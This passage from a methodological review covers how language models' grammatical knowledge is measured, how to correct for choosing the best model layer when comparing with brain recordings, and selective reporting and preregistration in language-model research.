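|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 59.0% and 55.6% | Neither team tried this |
| Reading its probabilities | 60% and 58% | At or near 100% on seven of eight constructions |

The two figures in each cell are for davinci2 and davinci3. For single sentences, reading the models' probabilities was hardly better than asking them. The large improvement came from presenting sentences in pairs, although the two teams argued mostly about prompting.

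Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why pairing matters so much. They treat a sentence's probability as the product of two things: how likely anyone is to express its message, and how likely they are to express it with or without an error. For a grammatical sentence s and its ungrammatical counterpart s′, with the same message m, this gives approximately

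log P(s) ≈ log P(m)

log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + constant

where ε is the small probability of an error. Subtracting one from the other removes the message and leaves the cost of the error. Without a matched pair, the message can outweigh the grammar. GPT-2, for example, gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons.

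A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that the log probabilities of messages have a standard deviation of 10 bits, and that an error lowers a sentence's log probability by 4 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 4. The model would score 84% on matched pairs, 61% on pairs of unrelated sentences, and about 58% when each sentence is judged against a single cut-off. Having two sentences to compare therefore adds very little, and most of the advantage of matched pairs comes from matching the messages.

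Hu's team tested the theory on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. In the English data, GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B gave the grammatical sentence the higher score in about 80% of pairs. But when the team pooled the sentences, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence outscored a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time under any of five scoring rules. The poor cut-off results are therefore what one would expect from a model that has learned the grammar but whose probabilities also reflect what people tend to talk about.

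This answers the objection that pairing sentences makes models appear to have knowledge they lack, but it doesn't make the model's task equivalent to the participants'. The participants could recognise a bad sentence without seeing its counterpart, so they could separate odd grammar from an unlikely message, whereas a sentence's total probability combines the two. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) instead looks for this distinction with probes on the model's activations. The researchers fit a probe to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, then test it on new sentences. If the probe still works, it can't be relying on probability alone.

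The critics also suggest that grammatical sentences may be more probable simply because similar word sequences are common in the training data. Their paper, *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025), compared grammatical sentences with rarer, ungrammatical, semantically odd and pragmatically odd versions in eight models, and concluded that probabilities are not a reliable proxy for grammaticality. The design shows why the cause of a gap in probability can't be inferred from the gap alone. But the semantically odd versions also convey a different message, so their gaps don't contradict the theory behind matched pairs.

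Sentences in which a nearby word suggests the wrong verb form offer a better test. In "The sisters who met Cheryl bake", the word before the verb favours "bakes". Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, found that accuracy on sentence pairs of this kind averaged 90.4% across six models and two methods, compared with 94.5% when nothing came between subject and verb. Common pairs of neighbouring words are unlikely to explain the 90.4%.

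### The two methods in newer models

The models in the original dispute are now outdated, but the two methods still give different results. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open models on 1,048 sentence pairs in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. Reading the probabilities was more accurate for models below 70 billion parameters, while asking the model was more accurate for those with 70 billion or more.

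Agreement between the two methods was low, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). If each method were right 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% of pairs by chance and on about 87% with a kappa of 0.25, so they would make mostly different mistakes. Song and colleagues also found that a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model. Asking therefore doesn't seem to be just a noisier way of reading the same probabilities.

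Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found a much larger advantage for asking in some current models. He tested whether 17 models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families understood emphasis. If Mary gave one book to her teacher, another to a friend, and nothing else to anyone, "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. The best result, 95.3%, came from asking the largest Gemma 4 model to choose between two sentences. Asking for a yes or no about one sentence at a time worked much worse.

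Pasternak suggests that models rarely produce capitals or bold type unprompted, so the probabilities of sentences containing them are a poor guide to what a model has learned. To test this, he marked emphasis with random symbols instead. Accuracy fell for both methods, but generally more for the probabilities. A forced choice significantly beat the probabilities in 12 of 34 combinations of model and prompt, up from 5. Probabilities can therefore underestimate what a model has learned, as prompts can, although probabilities did better than prompts in the smaller models.

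The bias towards "yes" has not proved general either. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found a bias towards "no" in English, even when the question changed from "Do you agree" to "Do you disagree". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports strong biases in current models, some towards "yes" and others towards "no", and notes that calibration can often remove them.

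### Length and scoring rules

Choosing one of the two methods still leaves many ways to calculate a score. Longer sentences tend to have lower probabilities, so researchers often adjust for the number of tokens, |s|:

- LP = log P(s), with no adjustment
- MeanLP = log P(s) / |s|
- PenLP = log P(s) / ((5 + |s|) / 6)^0.8
- SLOR = (log P(s) − log Pᵤ(s)) / |s|, where Pᵤ(s) is the product of the tokens' overall frequencies

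These rules can disagree about a pair from the original materials. One ungrammatical sentence starts with "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired" and ends with "was stolen later", but has no verb for what the athlete did. Adding "won" just before "was stolen" repairs it, but the added word has its own surprisal. Suppose each word is one token, the total surprisal is 92 bits without "won" and 97 with it, and the words' overall frequencies alone would give 150 and 163 bits.

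| Rule | Without "won" (16 words) | With "won" (17 words) | Preferred version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP | −92 | −97 | Ungrammatical |
| MeanLP | −5.75 | −5.71 | Grammatical |
| PenLP | −33.8 | −34.3 | Ungrammatical |
| SLOR | 3.63 | 3.88 | Grammatical |

The rules also matter in real data. Ide and colleagues compared nine scoring methods on large sets of English and Chinese pairs. The table gives the percentage correct for seven of them. A template is a statement such as "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable", followed by the sentence being judged.

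| Method | Llama-3, English | Llama-3-Instruct, English | Llama-3, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP | 79.6 | 77.1 | 83.2 |
| MeanLP | 77.1 | 74.8 | 74.5 |
| PenLP | 79.2 | 76.8 | 80.3 |
| LP with a template | 84.4 | 83.5 | 85.7 |
| LP with both sentences in a template | 71.8 | 61.8 | 68.2 |
| Asking the model to choose A or B | 77.4 | 81.9 | 68.0 |
| Comparing the probability of "yes" | 73.6 | 88.9 | 76.3 |

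People scored 88.6% on the English pairs. Depending on the method, a researcher could report that Llama-3-Instruct slightly outperforms people or that it falls 27 points short of them. Comparing the probability of "yes" gave the highest score for Llama-3-Instruct but one of the lowest for the base model, so no method is best for every model.

Adjusting for length lowered accuracy on these matched pairs, but MeanLP and SLOR did best when Hu's team pooled unmatched sentences in 2025. This makes sense because unmatched sentences differ much more in length. The adjustment can overcorrect within pairs. With templates, LP did worse when the grammatical sentence had more tokens than its counterpart, and PenLP did worse when it had fewer. The best rule also depends on the model. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that SLOR best matched human ratings in earlier work with recurrent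 networks, while PenLP was best for a later group of models.

### Why a significance correction cannot settle the dispute

Correcting for multiple tests guards against flukes among many results, but neither side's main finding is a fluke. The gap between people and models on ungrammatical sentences had a p-value below 0.001, which would still be significant if multiplied by two for the two methods or by nine for Ide and colleagues' scoring rules. The models' near-perfect scores on most matched pairs are also far from chance. Collecting more sentences would make both findings more certain but would not resolve the conflict between them.

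The disagreement is about what each number measures. Dentella and colleagues measured whether models can classify single sentences when asked, and davinci2 and davinci3 could barely do this. Hu's team measured whether models' probabilities respond to a grammatical contrast when the content stays the same, and the probabilities mostly did. "Human-like grammar" could refer to either ability, so researchers who define the term only after seeing the results can support either conclusion with sound statistics. A fairer comparison would have people judge single sentences and choose between the sentences in matched pairs, then score the models on both tasks by asking them and by reading their probabilities.

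## Correcting for selection

A significance correction couldn't settle the dispute over grammar, because the two teams measured different abilities. Corrections are more useful when researchers score many layers and report the best one. Suppose a team compares a model's 24 layers with brain recordings and divides each layer's score by its standard error to get a z-value. The best layer has z = 2.2. If the team had picked that layer in advance, its one-sided p-value would be 1 − Φ(2.2), or 0.014. Because the team picked it for its high score, that p-value is too low, and the score is probably too high.

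### Testing on data that played no part in the choice

The simplest correction is to split the data once. With an encoding model, the team fits a regression for every layer on one part of the data, picks the layer that best predicts another part, and scores only that layer on the rest. If the parts are independent, the final p-value needs no adjustment. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) point out in *Inference conditional on selection* that the team can choose by any method, even an exploration too informal to write down as a rule.

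Splitting the data leaves less for both choosing a layer and testing it. Suppose one layer has an expected z of 2.2 on the full data, and the team uses half to choose a layer and half to test it. The layer's expected z in the test half is only 2.2/√2, or 1.56, so its chance of passing a one-sided 5% test falls from 71% to 46%. The team is also less likely to choose that layer. If the other 23 layers are independent and have no true effect, it scores highest about 60% of the time with all the data but only about 37% of the time with half.

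Nested cross-validation uses the data more fully:

1. Set aside a fifth of the data.
2. Use ordinary cross-validation within the other four fifths to find the best layer.
3. Refit that layer on the four fifths and score it on the fifth set aside.
4. Repeat with each fifth in turn and average the five scores.

Nested cross-validation takes about five times as much computing as ordinary cross-validation. The rounds may pick different layers, so the average score describes the whole procedure rather than any one layer. Because the rounds share most of their training data, the usual standard error of the five scores is unreliable.

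*Assessing and tuning brain decoders* (Varoquaux, Raamana and colleagues, 2016) measured the precision of cross-validation on 31 tasks in which a classifier had to work out from brain data, for example, what a person was looking at. The estimated accuracy was typically uncertain by more than 10 percentage points in each direction. The paper recommends nested cross-validation for any tuning, but for one common family of classifiers, the default setting generally predicted as well as a tuned one. If the same is true of language model layers, a team could use earlier research to choose a layer in advance, lose little accuracy and have no selection to correct for.

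### Making the test stricter

The other corrections test the selected layer on the same data used to select it. With a Bonferroni correction, the p-value is 24 × 0.0139, or 0.33. This correction is valid however the layers are related, but it's too strict when they are similar.

A more exact approach asks how often the best of 24 worthless layers would reach 2.2. If the layers are independent, the answer is

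p = 1 − Φ(2.2)²⁴ = 0.29

If every pair of layers has a correlation of 0.9, it is only about 0.05. The Bonferroni figure stays at 0.33.

Researchers seldom know the correlations, but a permutation test on the maximum takes them into account automatically:

1. Score all 24 layers and record the highest score.
2. Rearrange the brain responses so that they no longer belong to the right sentences.
3. Score all 24 layers against the rearranged responses and record the highest score again.
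4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 999.
5. Add 1 to the number of rearranged maxima that equal or exceed the original, and divide by 1,000.

Every layer gets the same rearrangement, so similar layers stay similar. The test is valid if all the rearrangements are equally likely when the model and the brain are unrelated. The layers' scores should also be about equally noisy, or most of the maxima will come from the noisiest layers.

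Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Valid post-selection inference*, devised confidence intervals that remain valid however the researcher chose what to report. They worked on regression, where ten candidate predictors can produce 5,120 different coefficients, depending on which other predictors are in the model. Their argument also works for layers. Whichever layer the team reports, its error can't be larger than the largest error among all 24. The team therefore finds the number K that satisfies

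P(largest |error| / standard error ≤ K) = 0.95

and reports the chosen score plus or minus K standard errors. For 24 independent layers with a known amount of noise, K is 3.07 instead of the usual 1.96. The interval for the winner's true z becomes −0.87 to 5.27, compared with 0.24 to 4.16 without correction.

This guarantee covers informal choices and changes of mind, but the team must list the candidates before looking at the data. Berk and colleagues also assume that the errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and that a separate estimate of that variance is available. *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression* (Kuchibhotla, Brown and colleagues, 2018) extends the approach to dependent data and doesn't require the distributional assumptions to be correct.

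### Taking the win as given

*Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (Fithian, Sun and Taylor, 2014) proposes a different standard: "The answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." In its example, researchers test an effect only if its z-value is above 1 or below −1. Among the true nulls they test, the usual cut-off of 1.96 gives false positives 16% of the time. A cut-off of 2.41 brings the rate back to 5%. Methods that meet this standard are the best-known form of selective inference.

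For the best of several layers, the method starts from the fact that the winner's z-value must exceed the runner-up's. Suppose two layers have independent z-values Y₁ and Y₂, with true values μ₁ and μ₂ and a standard deviation of 1. Layer 1 wins, and Y₂ = l.

Given that Y₂ equals l, layer 1 wins exactly when Y₁ is above l. Because the layers are independent, Y₂ carries no other information about Y₁. Among all the datasets in which layer 1 beats a runner-up at l, Y₁ therefore follows a normal distribution with everything below l cut off. The chance that it reaches some value y above l is

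P(Y₁ ≥ y | Y₁ > l) = [1 − Φ(y − μ₁)] / [1 − Φ(l − μ₁)]

The unknown μ₂ has dropped out. To test whether layer 1 is worthless, set μ₁ to 0 and y to 2.2:

- If the runner-up had 2.0, p = 0.0139 / 0.0228 = 0.61.
- If the runner-up had 0.5, p = 0.0139 / 0.3085 = 0.045.

Among worthless layers that score above 2.0, 61% will score at least 2.2, so a score of 2.2 is unremarkable when the cutoff is 2.0. With a cutoff of 0.5, fewer than 5% of the worthless layers that pass will score that high.

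A close runner-up weakens the evidence for layer 1 because the conditional test checks whether layer 1 is related to the brain regardless of layer 2. With a runner-up at 2.0, layer 2 might be the one related to the brain, and layer 1 might have narrowly beaten it by luck. Two high scores are still better evidence of some relationship with the brain than one. If the team adds the two z-values and divides by √2, the combined z is 2.97 with a runner-up at 2.0 and 1.91 with a runner-up at 0.5.

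The team can also condition only on layer 1 having won and assume that layer 2 has no true effect. The p-value is then 1 − Φ(2.2)², or 0.028, regardless of layer 2's score, which equals the maximum-based p-value for two layers. In an example from Fithian and colleagues with scores of 2.9 and 2.5, the two-sided p-value is 0.007 with this assumption and 0.30 without it.

| Method | Layers | Result for z = 2.2 |
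|---|---|---|
| No correction | Any number | p = 0.014 |
| Bonferroni | 24 | p = 0.33 |
| Maximum, independent layers | 24 | p = 0.29 |
| Maximum, correlation of 0.9 | 24 | p = 0.05 |
| Simultaneous 95% interval, independent layers | 24 | −0.87 to 5.27 |
| Maximum, independent layers | 2 | p = 0.028 |
| Conditional, runner-up at 2.0 | 2 | p = 0.61 |
| Conditional, runner-up at 0.5 | 2 | p = 0.045 |

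The number of layers affects the conditional formula only through the runner-up, which tends to be higher when there are more layers. With 24 worthless independent layers, the runner-up averages 1.50, and a runner-up of exactly 1.50 would give p = 0.21.

The team can get a confidence interval from the same formula by finding every μ₁ that the test would not reject. With a runner-up at 0.5, the 90% interval for the true z runs from 0.07 to 3.8, close to the uncorrected 0.6 to 3.8. With a runner-up at 2.0, it runs from −12.8 to 3.2. The formula also gives a corrected estimate, the μ₁ at which the winner would score above 2.2 half the time. That estimate is 2.1 in the first case and −1.1 in the second. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that intervals of this kind have infinite width on average.

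### Correlated layers and gentler versions

Real layers aren't independent, but Lee, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso*, provide a more general formula. It applies to normally distributed data with known variances and correlations, whenever the selection amounts to a set of linear inequalities, such as "layer 1 scored higher than layer 2". If the two layers' noise has a correlation of ρ, the cut-off l becomes

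l = (Y₂ − ρY₁) / (1 − ρ)

For scores of 2.2 and 2.0 and a correlation of 0.9, the cut-off falls from 2.0 to 0.2, and p falls from 0.61 to 0.033. If luck had given layer 1 a lower score, it would have lowered layer 2's score almost as much, so layer 1 didn't need an unusually high score to win, only one above 0.2. But p is very sensitive to the correlation. A correlation of 0.8 would give p = 0.12, and few teams could tell 0.8 from 0.9 with the recordings they have.

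Lee and colleagues compared the methods on a diabetes dataset, using four predictors selected by the lasso, a form of regression that drops weak predictors. Data splitting gave intervals about 1.41 times as wide as the uncorrected ones, and Berk and colleagues' method gave intervals 1.36 times as wide. For strong effects, the conditional intervals were almost the same as the uncorrected ones. One of the four predictors was significant without correction but not under any of the three methods.

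Near-ties are still the weak point of the conditional method, but several variants reduce the problem by using less information to choose. In data carving, the researcher chooses using part of the data, as in a split, but tests on all of it and conditions on the choice. Fithian and colleagues simulated this with 100 observations, 200 candidate predictors and 7 real effects. When they used 75 observations to choose and the choice included all 7 real effects, carving detected a real effect 97% of the time and an ordinary split 47%.

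Another variant adds a little randomness to the choice. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes the highest-scoring candidate the most likely to win but gives close rivals a chance. The researcher limits how much quality the choice may lose on average. In one simulation, the choices were nearly as good as the top scorers, and the new intervals were about one-sixth as long as the standard conditional ones. But a team could repeat the random draw until it liked the result, so it would need to fix the random seed in advance.

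### Matching the guarantee to the claim

Bonferroni and simultaneous intervals contain the true value at least as often as they should, on average over all the candidates that might have won, but they can do so less often when a particular candidate wins. Neufeld and colleagues simulated a case in which one candidate had a true value of 4 and the others had 0. Bonferroni intervals meant to contain the winner's true value at least 90% of the time did so 98.3% of the time overall, but only 81.1% of the time when one of the others won. Neufeld and colleagues therefore prefer conditional methods, though they accept that these sometimes have almost no power.

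Bakshi and colleagues choose between a conditional and an average guarantee according to the question. A claim about drug A, tested because it won, needs the conditional guarantee, while a claim about whichever drug won may need only the average one. By the same reasoning, a claim that a model's best layer predicts the brain needs only the average guarantee, but a claim about layer 14 in particular, such as that it resembles a language area, needs the conditional one.

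Bonferroni and permutation tests adjust the p-value but leave the brain score inflated. A team that reports the best layer's score should therefore take it from held-out data, even if a permutation test has already shown that the effect is real.

### Neighbouring words and time order

All of these methods require the researcher to know which observations are independent. Neighbouring words usually aren't, because they share a topic and the fMRI signal blurs them together over several seconds. Fithian and colleagues warn that time series may not split into independent parts at all. Varoquaux and colleagues found that holding out single observations gave very optimistic results within a person, while holding out whole sessions removed most of the bias. Splitting the data by whole story is therefore safer than splitting words or sentences at random, which doesn't correct for selection, as the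 shuffled splits in the Pereira data showed.

Permutation has to account for time order for the same reason. Two slowly changing series can rise and fall together by chance, so unrelated slow series produce larger correlations than unrelated fast ones. Suppose a scan has 300 time points, and both the real responses and the model's predictions have a correlation of 0.8 from one time point to the next. Correlations between unrelated series of this kind have a standard deviation of about 0.123. Shuffling individual time points removes the slow changes and lowers the standard deviation to 0.058. An observed correlation of 0.127 then gives z = 2.2 and p = 0.014, when the correct values are about 1.03 and 0.15.

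One solution is to rotate the recording by a random amount, moving the end to the beginning, which keeps almost every time point next to its real neighbours. This assumes that the signal behaves the same way throughout, which isn't true if the response changes during the first minute or two of a story. Another solution is to pair the model's activations for one story with the brain responses to another, after trimming the stories to the same length. Any match that comes only from position in the story then appears in the rearranged data too, so it can't make the result significant. However, three stories have only six orders, so p can't fall below 1/6. The minimum is 1/24, or 0.042, with four stories and 1/40,320 with eight.

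### New people, new texts or both

Whether a study holds out people or texts determines what its result applies to. The creative thinking study tested a layer on new people, which doesn't show whether the result holds for new stimuli. A claim about people and language in general requires holding out both people and texts.

Holding out both people and texts leaves less data for choosing and testing. With ten people and eight stories, a team could choose the layer using five people and four stories, then test it on the other five people and the other four stories. Each step would use a quarter of the data. Encoding models can use another quarter, because the team has to fit the regression weights separately for each person and can fit the test participants' weights on their responses to the first four stories. If the team instead holds out a fifth of the people and a fifth of the texts at a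 time, it chooses on 64% of the data and tests on 4%, and it can average the results over all 25 combinations.

Having few stories is a problem even when they contain thousands of words. If the story is the independent unit, a one-sided 5% test on eight stories is significant only when the average effect is at least 0.67 times the standard deviation between stories. If four of the stories are used to choose the layer, the threshold for a test on the other four rises to 1.18. Leaving out one story at a time, as Hayakawa and Saggion did with their 12 texts, wastes less data.

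The conditional method is also less reliable with few stories, because it relies on knowing the standard error. A standard error estimated from eight stories is typically off by about a quarter. If the true standard error in the example were 25% larger than the estimate, the correct conditional p-value would be 0.11 instead of 0.045.

### A different layer for each voxel

Some researchers choose the best layer separately for each voxel, which increases the inflation. In the earlier example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 made the best of 24 equally good, independent layers score about 0.10 too high on average. Here, each voxel's score would have that same upward bias, so averaging over thousands of voxels would make the mean more precise without reducing the bias. If researchers instead pick one layer by its average score across 100 independent voxels, the noise shrinks to 0.005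 and the inflation to about 0.01.

A map that colours each voxel by its best layer can show tidy patches even when every layer is equally good, because neighbouring voxels share noise and so tend to have the same best layer. The team can check for this by making the map twice, from different stories, and comparing the results. To test individual voxels, it can run the permutation test on the maximum over both layers and voxels. With 24 layers and 10,000 voxels, a Bonferroni correction would require a z of about 5.1.

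Researchers don't seem to have used conditional inference in published comparisons of language models with brains or in published work on what models' internal layers do, although a thorough survey might turn up an example. The closest work is in general neuroimaging. *Selective Correlations* (2014) used conditional estimates for fMRI correlations selected for being high. In simulations, the method found active regions more often than data splitting did and gave less variable estimates. *Selective Inference for Sparse Multitask Regression with Applications in Neuroimaging* (2022) extended the approach to regressions with several outcomes. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same selection problem in language-model benchmarks.

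Conditional inference is hard to apply to brain scores because neighbouring layers have nearly equal scores, the method is sensitive to the correlation between them, and the number of stories is small. For most studies, choosing the layer on separate stories is likely to be more reliable. When there are too few stories to split, a permutation test on the maximum score across layers is a reasonable alternative.

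### Choices outside the correction

A correction accounts only for the choices the researcher includes in it. If the team in the example also tried two pooling methods, it picked the best of 48 scores. Correcting for all 48 as if they were independent would give p = 0.49, but a team that forgot the second pooling method would still report 0.29. Conditional inference is especially hard to apply correctly because the researcher has to state the selection rule exactly. Data splitting is less strict, but it works only while the test data stay untouched. If a team dislikes the result, changes the pooling method and tests again on the same stories, those stories are no longer held out.

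Correcting for selection cannot remove a confound. Karamolegkou and colleagues' hypothetical encoding model, which had learned only word length, would do about as well on new people and new texts, because the new data would also involve long and short words. A permutation test would correctly reject the hypothesis that the model and the brain are unrelated. Correction also cannot fix a measure that doesn't suit the question. Even a perfectly corrected linear predictivity score can't show whether a model and the brain arrange sentences in the same way.

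## Selective reporting and preregistration

A correction for selection can't account for analyses that a team ran but never mentioned. The same problem affects a literature when teams publish supportive results and leave out the rest. The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers file a time-stamped record of their hypotheses and planned analyses before they know the results.

### Two reviews of the evidence

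In a 2023 survey of more than 30 brain studies, Karamolegkou and colleagues called the evidence ambiguous. They saw some reason for optimism because larger and better models tended to match the brain more closely. But only 4–40% of voxels typically showed significant correlations, and the field had no standard set of controls, so shallow properties such as word length might explain the matches.

In one study from the survey, Minnema and Herbelot (2019) used the Pereira recordings to predict features of the text from brain activity. They scored the predictions with several metrics and got positive results only with pairwise matching accuracy, the lenient metric in the earlier word-length example.

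López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, were more positive after testing two ideas against 25 fMRI studies from 2023 to 2025. The first, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, is that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they improve, so better models should also match brains more closely. The second is that intermediate layers match the brain better than final layers do. They rated how far each study agreed with each idea, describing the ratings as qualitative, and concluded that the evidence supported both ideas, though not uniformly.

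Their review includes contrary results. Lin and colleagues found that much of the apparent benefit of size disappeared in a comparison with untrained models. After controlling for size, Gao and colleagues found no significant benefit from training models to follow instructions. Five of the 25 studies used the Pereira recordings, and four have the same first author, so a single flaw in a dataset or a laboratory's methods could affect several of them.

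### Why counting supportive papers misleads

Suppose that 20 of 25 published studies support a hypothesis. If a share p of all the studies that teams ran were supportive, and teams were k times as likely to publish a supportive result as an unsupportive one, then

published share = k·p / (k·p + 1 − p)

The same published share of 80% fits very different values of p.

| How much likelier a supportive result is to appear (k) | Share of all studies that were supportive |
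|---|---|
| Equally likely | 80% |
| Twice as likely | 67% |
| 4 times as likely | 50% |
| 8 times as likely | 33% |

A reader who knows only the count can't tell these cases apart. Adding more published studies doesn't help, because they are selected in the same way.

A related problem arises if each study reports only its best layer, because averaging 25 scores won't remove the inflation. The hypothesis about intermediate layers also needs a baseline, since 22 of the layers in a 24-layer model are neither first nor last. The term "intermediate" is also vague. López-Cardona and colleagues describe a study in which LLaMA models peaked in relatively early layers and OPT models about three-quarters of the way through, and a reviewer could count both results as support for the hypothesis.

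A meta-analysis, which combines effect sizes instead of counting papers, would be better. Karamolegkou and colleagues call for one but say that the variety of metrics is an obstacle. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of methods for using AI models more efficiently, points out that researchers also need effect sizes to run the standard checks for missing studies. One such check, the funnel plot, shows each study's effect against its precision. If small studies with weak effects are missing, one side of the plot has a gap.

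### Opportunity is easier to show than omission

An auditor can easily show that researchers in this field could report selectively, but has to know which analyses a team ran to show that it left any out. More than half of the entries in Karamolegkou and colleagues' summary table list a single metric, but a team that reports one metric may have calculated only one. Hadidi and colleagues found that only one of eight studies with shuffled splits clearly reported the shuffling, though an unclear description of a split is poor reporting of methods rather than evidence of a hidden result.

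Neither review tests for missing results, and audits of this kind are hard to find for comparisons between language models and people, so there is no good basis for saying how common selective reporting is here. Some teams, including Kuribayashi and colleagues and Ismayilzada and colleagues, have published results that weakened their own claims.

*The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) reports a simple audit of 1,122 cases in which researchers proposed an AI method to replace an existing one. It compared how often papers left out the computing cost when the AI method performed better and when it didn't, and found no sign of a difference (p = 0.814). A similar audit of brain studies could check whether papers leave out the noise ceiling or the scores of other layers more often when the headline score is low, though it would miss studies that were never published.

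*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), which analyses how design choices affect language models' performance, makes the same distinction. Researchers can correct for noisy results that look large among the published ones, but they can't observe unreported designs. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) proves that published test statistics alone can't set an upper limit on the severity of selective reporting, so a normal-looking set of published results doesn't rule out a serious problem.

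The evidence from psychology is stronger. Vaccaro cites a 2015 project in which 97% of the original studies had significant results but only 36% of the replications did, with effects about half as large. Preregistered studies also tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. Selective reporting would produce both patterns, though researchers may also preregister different kinds of hypotheses. We can't infer from these patterns how common selective reporting is in language-model research, where samples, measures and habits differ.

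### Proposals for language research

van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, searched the main archive of papers on natural language processing (NLP) and found four that mentioned preregistration, two of which shared their own. They drafted lists of questions for different kinds of study. For an experiment, the researcher states the hypotheses, the variables and how to measure them, the data and how to split them, the settings and the planned tests. The researcher also says how well they know the data and how far earlier work with the same data shaped the hypotheses.

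van Miltenburg and colleagues favour going further, to registered reports. A journal reviews the plan before the study begins and promises to publish the results if the team follows it. This removes the journal's reason to prefer positive results, and reviewers can catch a flaw while there is still time to fix it. They knew of no NLP journal that offered the format.

In Vaccaro's template for experiments with AI models as participants, researchers also report their pilot work: how many prompts they tried, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. To show that a result is robust, a team lists every model and prompt in advance and reports them all. A team that names three models and reports all three provides better evidence than one that tests six and reports the three that worked. A team can also register a whole set of specifications, as one did in a study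 of circuits, the parts of a model that carry out a particular task.

Some economists had argued that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that preregistration is more necessary when experiments are this cheap and fast, because a team can try many versions without leaving a record. Choices of layer and pooling method raise the same problem, since a team that has already extracted a model's activations can try another combination with little extra work.

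### Registering when the data are already public

Researchers register a clinical trial before the first patient joins, so there are no results to see yet. In a study of language models and brains, the recordings may have been online for years, and anyone can download the model. A team could run every specification, register the one with the best result, and then run it again as a preregistered test. The registration would have a genuine time stamp even though the team had already seen the results.

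van Miltenburg and colleagues recommend registering anyway, provided that nobody has yet produced the system's outputs and scores. This is reasonable for a new model on an old benchmark. It is weaker for the Pereira recordings, where published scores for dozens of models already suggest which layers and pooling methods will do well.

Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, raise a problem with the timing of preregistration through a dialogue between two invented philosophers. If researchers must register before anyone collects the data, each dataset allows only one registered study, and few NLP papers introduce new data. If they may register later, they can test their hypotheses first and register only the one that worked.

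Part of a public dataset can still serve as a test if the researchers haven't looked at it. Chen (2026) took this approach in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, a study of how researchers evaluate descriptions of a model's internal features. In these evaluations, a language model reads a description and judges whether marked words in a text fit it. Chen found that a rule could do well at this task by counting the marks, without using the description. One version of the rule, found only after exploring the data, scored 0.905. Chen then preregistered a test of that exact rule on 500 other features, where it scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models. The paper puts a dagger next to every analysis that Chen chose after seeing the data. Because the data were public, readers still have to trust that Chen hadn't already looked at the 500 features.

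### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to guard against p-hacking (changing an analysis until it gives the desired result) without relying on trust.

1. The team develops its procedure on current models.
2. It registers the prompts, settings, analysis and exclusion rules, along with exact criteria for which future models are eligible.
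3. It waits until a developer releases the first eligible model.
4. It runs the registered analysis on that model.

Researchers cannot tune a prompt to a model that does not exist yet. The protocol also relies on the fact that prompts that mislead one model often fail to mislead the next.

Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with no true effect. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, and a "hack" succeeded if they labelled at least 3% as AI. In the other, models judged which day had fewer calories in 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days. The second day had fewer about half the time, and a hack succeeded if the models chose it in at least 53% of pairs. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models from four companies.

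In the review task, 17 of 23 successful hacks (74%) failed on the next model, as did 32 of 44 (73%) in the food task. Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20, though with only seven cases, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 49% to 97%.

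These rates need comparing with chance. Across all models and settings with usable answers, 12% of combinations passed the threshold in the review task and 24% in the food task, as calculated from the published results. If success on one model were unrelated to success on the next, about 88% and 76% of hacks would fail to carry over. Hacks in the review task carried over more often than that, so some prompts worked as hacks on successive models. In the food task, they carried over at nearly the rate expected by chance. A model that guessed on every pair would reach 53% about 31% of the time, and only two of the 44 hacks reached 59%, the level Thomas and colleagues give for significance. Most of the food hacks may therefore have been luck, and new data could have exposed them as well as a new model did.

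The protocol worked reasonably well against a more strategic researcher. When Thomas and colleagues assumed the researcher would register the setting with the strongest false effect, or the one that had worked most often, at least 60% of hacks still failed. When they used models from only one company, at least 50% failed, though some of those samples were very small. When they built real effects into the food data, the next model detected them about as often as a repeat test on the same model did. The median wait for a new model would have been about ten days.

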